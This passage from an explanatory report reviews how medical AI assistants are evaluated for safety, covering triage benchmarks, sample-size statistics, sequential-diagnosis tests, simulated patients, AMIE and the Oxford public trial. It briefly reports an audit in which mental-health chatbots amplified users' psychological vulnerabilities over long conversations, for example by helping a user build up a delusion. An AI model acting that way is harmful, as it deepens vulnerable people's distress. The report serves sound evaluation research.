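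"Diverge" is a strong word for these results. Between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk in all six conditions, so fewer errors generally meant fewer dangerous ones. The largest gain in accuracy also brought the largest gain in safety, but no product could reproduce it because the clinician wrote the explanation knowing the answer. Accuracy was a poor guide to safety mainly among the realistic set-ups, which differed only slightly but are the ones a provider has to choose between.

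Confidence was not much help in catching high-risk errors. With the question alone, it averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With the multi-step search, it averaged 96.8% and 93.0%. If a hospital sent only low-confidence answers to a clinician, many high-risk errors would go unreviewed.

Another approach is to score safety and effectiveness separately. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with CSEDB, a set of 2,069 open-ended questions that 32 specialists wrote or revised. Its 17 safety measures include whether a model misses a severe allergy or a lethal drug interaction, and its 13 effectiveness measures include whether the model follows guidelines. Each measure has a weight from 1 to 5, with 5 for errors that could kill.

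Six models from 2025 averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. Their scores were 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. The gap between safety and effectiveness may partly reflect the marking, because more of the safety measures give no credit for a partly right answer. The highest-scoring model, MedGPT, comes from Medlinker, which employs some of the researchers, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

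CSEDB also measures how much a model's answers vary between runs, using a score called worst at *k*. The researchers collected ten answers from each model to each of 60 questions, then calculated the expected score of the worst answer among *k* of them. DeepSeek-R1 scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 when *k* was 1 to 3, but only about 0.4 when *k* was 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below 0.1. Most models' scores fell less steeply with a less random setting. An assistant that answers thousands of patients in a clinic will eventually give some of its worst answers, and an average over runs doesn't show how bad those are.

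### Under-triage and over-triage

For the portal assistant, the most important severe error is under-triage. Developers can usually reduce it by accepting more over-triage.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found this trade-off in mental health cases. They turned 112 vignettes into messages, each containing everything a chatbot needed to choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), always by advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases the most.

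The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent than others but set different thresholds between urgency levels. A provider may therefore be able to correct some triage errors by adjusting the thresholds, without a better model. Asking the chatbot how sure it was would not have helped, since it reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies and in almost all other cases.

An independent test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health product OpenAI launched in January 2026, found a much higher miss rate. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels, from staying at home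 to going to an emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), 28 of them for a severe asthma attack and the other five for diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In one asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. It also over-triaged 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by suggesting a routine visit and never by sending them to an emergency department.

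Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six general models the same vignettes and varied the format of the questions and answers. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when patients wrote in everyday language and the models replied in prose, and 21% when the models answered the same messages with a single letter.

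Graders had classed the advice in every missed prose reply as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the two vignettes without test results, the advice was typically to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. A physician who checked a sample of the replies thought some of this advice was appropriate, and disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma attack was clearly an emergency.

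The replication did not include ChatGPT Health, so it can't show that the product would have done better in another format. But it shows that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how many emergencies such a product misses. The figure rests on two conditions, one of them disputed, and on a format that patients don't use. Product design also seems to matter, since Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark.

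Ramaswamy and colleagues found a failure that does not depend on a disputed label. A man described suicidal thoughts, and a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the same message also included normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of the 16. Testers can look for such failures by adding irrelevant facts to a case and checking whether the safeguards still work.

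The answer format also affects whether a test can detect when a system fails to defer. A safe system should ask for missing information, or pass the case to a person, when it can't responsibly decide. In the ChatGPT Health test, the system was told to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models reply in prose, the models asked the patient a question in 37% of replies, and in 60% they made their advice conditional on a fact they did not have.

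To measure deferral, the clinic could include messages that lack an essential fact or fall outside the intended use, such as the parent's question about a baby. It would count how often the assistant asks for the missing fact or hands the message over when it should. It would also need to count unnecessary handovers, because an assistant that handed over every message would never fail to defer.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

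The clinic claims that the assistant under-triages at most 2% of emergencies. Suppose the clinic tests *n* emergencies and the assistant under-triages none of them. Its true under-triage rate could still be above zero, because an assistant with a low rate will often make no such errors in a small test. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 150 emergencies and no misses, the bound is 3/150, or 2%, which is just enough to support the clinic's claim.

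About 5% of the clinic's conversations are emergencies, so a random sample would need about 3,000 conversations, more than three months of traffic, to contain 150 emergencies. The clinic could instead search its files for 150 emergencies and test the model on those, then use a separate random sample to measure over-triage. The search has to include emergencies that the nurses missed at first, or the test will contain only the easier ones.

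Over-triage is common, so measuring it takes far fewer messages. If the assistant sent 8% of 1,000 non-emergency patients to emergency care, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.3% to 9.7%, which is below the clinic's 10% limit.

A single missed emergency raises the number of cases needed to support the same 2% bound.

| Missed emergencies | Emergencies needed | Conversations needed, if unselected |
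|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 240 | About 4,800 |
| 2 | About 315 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 390 | About 7,800 |

The clinic has to choose the test size in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good would make the bound too optimistic. A small test is also likely to reject a good assistant. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, would miss none of 150 emergencies only 22% of the time. A test with 1,000 emergencies and at most 12 misses allowed would pass the same assistant about 79% of the time. The clinic sees only 500 emergencies a year, so the larger test is more realistic for a manufacturer that can combine records from many clinics.

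The bound applies only to emergencies like those in the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, but missed 28 of 32 on asthma. Applying the rule of three to the 128 responses gives a bound of 2.3%, which would be far too low for asthma.

The problem is similar for patient groups. If 30 of the clinic's 150 emergencies involve patients over 75, finding no severe errors among those 30 supports an upper bound of only 10% on the error rate for that group. In the ChatGPT Health test, under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the difference was not significant. But the data were compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, so they neither establish nor rule out a serious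 disparity. To make a claim about a group, a provider has to test enough severe cases from that group.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running 15 emergencies ten times each provides weaker evidence than running 150 different emergencies once each. If the assistant recognises a typical heart attack the first time, it will probably do so again, so the nine extra runs add little information about other emergencies. In the ChatGPT Health test, 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, so they are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than responses about 64 different patients would be.

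The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the results are within a case. It is 0 if runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if all runs of a case give the same result. With *m* runs per case, the number of independent cases that the results are roughly worth is:

> Total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

Wu and colleagues found an ICC between 0.5 and 0.85 in NOHARM. With those values, the clinic's 150 runs would be equivalent to only 17 to 27 independent cases. If no run contained a severe error, the upper bound on the severe error rate would be between 11% and 18% instead of 2%.

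Studies can account for this by calculating uncertainty across cases instead of runs. Weilnhammer and colleagues did so for their 415 emergency trials, which came from giving 28 vignettes to 15 chatbots. Their confidence interval for the 5.5% miss rate ran from 1.8% to 15.9%. If the trials had been 415 separate cases, the interval would have been about 4% to 8%.

Repeated runs are still the right way to find inconsistent behaviour. If the assistant misses a particular emergency one time in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing at least one miss. The clinic needs many different emergencies to estimate the miss rate, and several runs of each to find the ones that the assistant handles unreliably.

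### Comparing the system with people

Doctors make severe errors too. If a model makes a severe error in 3% of consultations, critics of harm scores can reasonably object that nobody can tell whether that rate is better than existing care without a comparable rate for doctors.

Wu and colleagues compare the models with a baseline that recommends no action at all. This baseline led to potential severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than any of the models. The comparison matters for patients who can't get a specialist's opinion, but the baseline is easy to beat. The doctors who sent these questions would probably have done something while they waited for an answer.

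In the first version of the study, ten internal medicine physicians also answered 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. In the revised version, 101 physicians wrote plans for the cases, and the same grader marked them against the same list. These plans are a fairer baseline than doing nothing, though physicians may not write down obvious steps that they would take in practice.

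Human performance also varies between studies. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same level as physicians for 53.1% of about 1,500 children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. In Yang and colleagues' triage test, nurses were right 85% of the time. The clinic therefore has to measure its own nurses on the same messages, against the same reference standard, because it can't rely on a published figure for nurses' accuracy.

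With that comparator, the clinic can test for non-inferiority, which means showing that the assistant is not worse than the nurses by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The clinic calculates a confidence interval for the difference in miss rates, and the assistant passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

Suppose the nurses miss 3.0% of 1,000 emergencies and the assistant misses 3.2% of another 1,000. The difference is 0.2 points, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.5 points. The assistant would pass with a margin of 2 points and fail with a margin of 1. A margin of 2 points would allow up to ten more missed emergencies a year at this clinic, so the clinic should be able to explain what patients gain in return, such as an answer at night.

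A non-significant difference between models does not show that one is non-inferior to another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Severe under-triage occurred in 2 of 150 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 5 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8 from Grok 4.1. The differences were not significant (*P* = 0.165), but the study was too small to show whether the fourfold difference between Grok and ChatGPT was due to chance.

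If the assistant and the nurses both truly miss 3% of emergencies, the clinic would need about 900 emergencies in each group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 percentage points. With a margin of 1 point, it would need about 3,600. It would need fewer if the nurses and the assistant judged the same messages and tended to miss the same cases.

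## Tests in which the model must gather the information itself

The clinic drew its 150 emergencies from finished conversations, in which a nurse had already asked the questions. In the portal, the assistant has to ask them. Suppose a 61-year-old woman who is having a heart attack writes that she has indigestion and that antacids aren't helping. If asked, she will say that the discomfort spreads to her jaw, that she is sweating, and that climbing the stairs made it worse. A vignette would state all three facts, and most current models would probably send her to emergency care. The assistant in the portal may never learn these facts if it doesn't ask.

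The model has to notice what the caller hasn't mentioned and choose its questions well, since asking about jaw pain is more useful than asking about her diet. If she says she ate a spicy dinner, which fits indigestion, and then that she is sweating, which doesn't, the model has to revise its assessment. It also has to decide when to stop. If it stops too soon, it will miss the jaw pain, but every extra question delays the ambulance and gives her another chance to hang up.

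Few studies test these decisions. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out that nearly all research on models' clinical decisions uses static tasks, such as naming a diagnosis from a complete vignette, whereas in practice the information arrives bit by bit.

### Cases revealed in fixed stages

In the simplest design, testers split a written case into parts and reveal them in a set order. For the woman with indigestion, the model would read her complaint and history and list the possible causes. It would then choose tests, read the results, name the diagnosis and plan the treatment. Graders mark each stage separately, so they can see where a model goes wrong.

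*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models this way on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model went through every case three times, with its earlier answers kept in the conversation. The questions asked for every correct option on a list, and medical students matched the models' free-text answers to the options.

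All the models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Most models failed to give a fully correct list on more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models, unlike doctors, settle on one answer too early instead of keeping several possibilities open. They also conclude that models are not ready to advise patients without supervision.

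Strict marking explains part of the 80% failure rate, because an answer counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get the whole list right only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). On the study's other measure, which seems to give credit for partly right answers, models still scored about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. That large gap matters for an assistant that has to act on early, incomplete information. But a model can fail these questions by listing too many conditions as well as too few, so the failure rate alone doesn't show that models commit too early.

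The researchers also combined the results of the five kinds of question into a single score, PrIME-LLM, meant to reward balanced ability. They plot a model's five accuracies on the spokes of a pentagon, join the points, and divide the enclosed area by the area for a perfect model. If *a* to *e* are the accuracies in order around the pentagon, this works out as:

> PrIME-LLM = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5

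A model with 80% accuracy on every spoke scores 0.64, and one with 90% scores 0.81. The formula roughly squares the average, which is probably the main reason the models looked further apart on this score (0.64 to 0.78) than on plain accuracy (0.81 to 0.90). The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The order of the spokes also affects the score, since a model with 100% on three spokes and 0% on two would score 0.4 if the zeros were adjacent and 0.2 if they weren't. A provider would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

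The study probably understates what current products can do. Rao and colleagues switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, and their newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are now about a year old. The study had no human comparison group. A more basic limit is that the model never chooses what information to gather. At the second stage it receives the history and results whether or not it would have asked for them, so a model that would never have asked the woman about her jaw can still get full marks for her diagnosis.

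### Cases revealed on request

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, releases facts only when someone asks for them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. The model or doctor being tested reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file. It supplies the finding they asked for, without interpreting it, and refuses vague requests such as "blood work".
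4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as they like.
5. Once they commit to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same.
6. Software adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit to a doctor.

People often asked for results that the published cases didn't contain. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which hinted that the question wouldn't lead to the diagnosis. The researchers then had it invent a result consistent with the case, without revealing that the result was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

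Microsoft built a system for this kind of test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second picks tests that would tell them apart, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

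In one case from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it and a test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

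The final version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, describes a patient with scurvy who had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5 working alone ordered several tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test.

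The *Science* study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with 325 records of emergency department admissions. The accuracies below come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), except the figure for doctors without references, which comes from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

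| | Journal cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist physicians | 36.1% with references, 22% without | 46.8% |

These differences are large. The preprint included only journal cases, which journals choose because they are baffling, so a system could do well on them by always suspecting something rare. The emergency cases address this objection because they were more typical, and MAI-DxO was still 33 points ahead.

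The resources available to each side also affect the comparison. MAI-DxO could run a debate among five roles before every step, while the doctors worked alone. On the journal cases, the doctors could use textbooks and online references, which seem to have added about 14 points to their accuracy. EconoTimes notes that the study did not test teams of specialists, although a generalist would normally refer such patients. In the preprint, 21 doctors typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The hospital doctors who first solved such cases could consult colleagues and would often have had days to work on them.

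The study therefore gives good evidence that MAI-DxO would beat a lone generalist at naming a diagnosis from a well-kept case file. It gives less evidence of how much the panel of five contributes. In the preprint, o3 reached 78.6% accuracy alone and 81.9% with the panel, so the underlying model accounted for most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors. The panel more clearly reduced the cost per case, from $7,850 to $4,735.

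None of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms on them. The emergency cases may not be enough to measure them either, because a typical emergency department patient is probably sicker than someone writing to a clinic's portal. About 95% of the portal's patients have no emergency, and a system that always looks for a hidden disease could send far too many of them for tests.

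Unlike a typical patient, the Gatekeeper also replies in clinical language, interprets every medical term correctly and gives every date accurately. If the assistant asked about "radiation of the pain", the Gatekeeper would report pain in the jaw, but the woman with indigestion might think the question was about X-rays and say no.

### Simulated patients

To include such misunderstandings, a test needs someone who talks like a patient. A simulated patient is a language model with a script. For the woman with indigestion, the script would contain her opening message, the facts she knows, and rules for revealing them, such as using everyday words and mentioning the jaw only if asked where the discomfort spreads. The assistant and the simulated patient exchange messages until the assistant gives advice. A grader then scores the advice and checks which important facts the assistant found.

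Johri and colleagues introduced one of the best-known tests of this kind, CRAFT-MD, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They turned 2,000 written cases, mostly exam questions, into conversations. A model could receive each case as a finished vignette or through a simulated patient, and the difference between the two scores shows how much worse the model did in conversation. GPT-4 did best of the four models.

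| What GPT-4 received | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The vignette, with answer options | 82% |
| The vignette, without options | 49% |
| A conversation, without options | 26% |

Without answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell another 23 points, from 49% to 26%, when it had to gather the facts through conversation instead of reading them in a vignette. Missing facts can't explain the whole drop. GPT-4 collected the full relevant history in about 71% of conversations. If it had done as well in those conversations as it did with the vignettes, it would have got at least 35% right overall (49% of 71%), even if it had failed every other case. It probably also had trouble combining facts scattered over many messages.

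All four models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because it separates two problems with different remedies. If the portal assistant does well on a complete case but badly in conversation, and its transcripts show that it never asked about the jaw, the provider should improve the assistant's questions. Better questions won't help if the assistant asked about the jaw, got the answer and still recommended antacids.

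The simulated patient may also reveal the whole script in its first reply, which makes the test too easy, or invent a symptom that changes the right answer. A provider should check a sample of transcripts against the scripts and report both kinds of error, much as Microsoft's physicians checked the Gatekeeper. It should also use more than one model as the patient, because replies from the same model the system runs on may be unusually easy for the system to follow.

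### Harm that builds over many turns

A conversation can be harmful even if each reply looks acceptable. Suppose a man who isn't sleeping tells a chatbot that his sister has stopped calling, and the chatbot sympathises. He says she may be avoiding him on purpose, and it replies that this must hurt. A grader who saw only that second reply would probably call it kind. Twenty messages later, he believes his family is plotting against him, and the chatbot is helping him list the evidence.

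An audit in *Nature Medicine* of 810 conversations about mental health found that chatbots frequently amplified people's psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026). Single-message tests, such as Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests of psychiatric triage, can't detect this sort of harm, because a chatbot could recognise every emergency that a patient states plainly and still make a delusion or an eating disorder worse over an evening of conversation.

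To look for the problem, graders need to read whole conversations and compare the end with the beginning. They can ask whether the man's belief became firmer, whether the chatbot ever questioned it, and at which message it should have suggested help from a person. Length also matters for simpler failures. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 26% of conversations with 30 replies will contain at least one unsafe reply. In practice the chances are not independent, because a model that has agreed with something once tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

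Auditors have good reason to concentrate on people at risk, so a high rate of harm in an audit doesn't mean that the same share of ordinary users is harmed. The provider of a mental health product can use such an audit to find out which vulnerabilities its system makes worse. To estimate how many users are affected, the provider also needs to know how many of them have those vulnerabilities and how long they talk to the system.

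### Patient actors and the practical exam

Medical schools faced the same problem with students long before language models existed. They usually address it with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, a series of short consultations with patient actors. Every student meets the same patients, and examiners score every student against the same list.

The actor playing the woman with indigestion would learn her symptoms and the order in which to reveal them. She would also have a worry, perhaps that she is looking after her grandson and can't leave the house, and a question to ask at the end, such as "Can't this wait until morning?" The examiners would check whether the student asked where the discomfort spreads, recognised a possible heart attack, called an ambulance and dealt with her worry about her grandson. The actor would then rate the student on whether she felt listened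 to and would follow the advice. Exam questions and staged cases leave out this rating by the patient.

Google has used the method in several studies of AMIE, its research system for medical conversations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. For each scenario, a patient actor had one text conversation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialists judged the conversations and the lists of possible diagnoses. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it did better on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and on 25 of the actors' 26, which included empathy.

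Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from the physicians' conversations instead of its own. Its accuracy was about the same, which suggests that the physicians had gathered information about as well as AMIE, and that AMIE's advantage was mainly in interpreting the answers. For a provider whose main worry is whether a system asks the right questions, this result is more modest than the 30 out of 32.

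Consulting by text gave AMIE an important advantage over the doctors, who rarely consult by typing to a stranger and could not hear, see or physically examine the patient. AMIE used only text, so it lost no information it would normally have. It can also write a long, considerate reply in seconds, which probably raised its scores for empathy. The results are more relevant to a text service like the clinic's portal than to a visit in person, although even for the portal a fair comparison would be with nurses who are used to the work.

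Much of medicine happens after the first consultation. When the man with the cough returns after switching to losartan, someone has to check his blood pressure, read his blood tests and decide whether to change the dose. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, which Google's researchers posted in 2025 and *Nature* published in June 2026, tested AMIE over several visits with the same patient actors. One part of the system talked to the patient while another read clinical guidelines and drafted the management plan. In the 2025 version, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios. They judged its plans non-inferior overall, and more precise about treatments and tests.

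Tests over several visits can catch errors that a single visit wouldn't reveal, such as forgetting that a drug failed last month or never following up an abnormal result. In this study, though, the researchers based the scenarios on British guidelines and had the specialists judge how well the plans followed guidelines, which favors a system that reads guidelines before it answers. Many real patients can't tolerate the recommended drug or have several conditions whose guidelines conflict, so a good plan for them may have to depart from the guidelines.

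In August 2026 Google moved on to live video, again with simulated consultations, as Palepu (2026) reports in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. Video restores some of the information that doctors lost in text consultations, and it tests new skills. A system that can see the woman with indigestion might notice that she is pale or pressing a fist to her chest when she has mentioned only heartburn. It could also misread a dim picture or talk over her when she pauses for breath. Actors can imitate a clenched fist and short sentences, but not grey skin or a real rash, so a simulation tests the system's conversation better than its ability to recognize visual signs.

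### How far the patients resemble real ones

The main advantage of all these methods is that the clinic controls the test. It can write scripts for 150 emergencies in a few weeks, including conditions it might see once in ten years, and no patient is harmed if the assistant misses a heart attack. The clinic can rerun every script whenever the model changes, and a new failure is easy to trace because only the system has changed. It can also alter one detail, such as the patient's age or grasp of English, and see whether the advice changes.

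However, the person writing a script knows the answer, and doctors tend to write the symptoms they learned to look for. The set may therefore leave out cases such as a heart attack whose only symptom is tiredness. The clinic can reduce this bias by basing scripts on old cases. Ten conversations from the same script are repeated runs of one case, even if the simulated patient words its replies differently each time.

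The larger problem is that simulated patients are often more articulate and cooperative than real ones. They answer the question they were asked, in full sentences, and stay until the end. A real woman having a heart attack might answer three questions with "yeah", ignore the one about sweating because she thinks the room is hot, and leave to put her grandson to bed. An assistant that needs eight questions to recognise a heart attack could pass every simulated test and still miss hers, because she left after four. Patient actors portray fear or annoyance more convincingly, but they too have memorised their symptoms and are paid to finish the conversation. They also cost far more than software, which limits most studies to a hundred or two hundred scenarios.

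Providers can write some of this difficulty into the scripts for simulated patients, who might give two-word answers, misremember when the pain began, insist that it is only indigestion, or stop replying after the fourth question. Each behavior should be as common in the test as it is in the clinic's own portal. If a third of real patients stop replying early and only 2% of simulated ones do, the test is too easy. The clinic can also count how often the assistant had given safe advice before the patient stopped replying.

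A simulation that matches the portal on message length and early departures may still misrepresent how people interpret advice or act on it. In the Oxford trial, researchers compared simulated users with real ones, and the simulated users did not predict how the real users would fare.

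## Tests with members of the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care. Tests with members of the public measure that decision as well as the chatbot's advice.

### The Oxford trial

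Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people judge what might be wrong and what kind of care they need. In late summer and autumn 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, as a real patient's life does. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed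 the conditions each patient might have. Their combined lists became the reference standard for diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each participant did at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

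The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
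| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the models named relevant conditions much less often than the models alone did, and significantly less often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies that it did so in somewhat less than half of cases. Participants who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

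In the trial, people were better at naming the condition when they used online searches or their own judgment than when they used a language model. There was no significant difference in choosing care, which matters more to a patient's safety. In a summary for general readers, Bean and colleagues conclude more broadly that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment".

### Where the right answers got lost

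For a conversation to help, the user has to tell the model the important facts, the model has to respond with good advice, and the user has to pick out that advice and act on it. The share of cases in which GPT-4o named a relevant condition was 29 percentage points lower in conversation with participants than when the model worked alone. The share was at least another 31 points lower in the participants' final answers.

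To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts by hand, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three could have pointed to gallstones.

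Doctors take a history because patients often can't tell which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what a patient first says and a case that is ready for medical reasoning. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients.

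The models also made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation with someone in the UK, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

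In one alarming example, two participants described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According to Bean and colleagues, only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly.

Sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of haemorrhage, so mentioning it should make the advice more urgent. But the advice to the first participant was dangerous even without that detail, because the same three symptoms can mean meningitis. A good doctor would have sent that patient to hospital and asked how the headache began.

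Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often and its users named the fewest relevant conditions, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

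Finding the advice on what to do can be just as hard. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user writes only "I feel dizzy". The reply is full of relevant medical content, but a layperson can't easily tell from it what to do now. If the woman with indigestion got a reply that covered antacids, diet and stress before mentioning heart attacks in the fourth paragraph, a grader might mark it correct, but she could easily stop reading after the part about antacids.

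Some participants relied on poor cues. One explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the model's answers. Others did well, including one with the kidney stone scenario who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Whether cheaper tests predicted the results

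A trial with 1,298 people takes far more work than an exam or a simulation, so Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted the trial's results. They added these comparisons after registering their plan for the main trial.

The researchers selected 236 exam questions from MedQA that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios. For each of the three models and each scenario, they compared the model's score on the related questions with the accuracy of the participants who had used that model for that scenario. The model's exam score was higher than participants' accuracy on the level of care in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy on conditions in all 30. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

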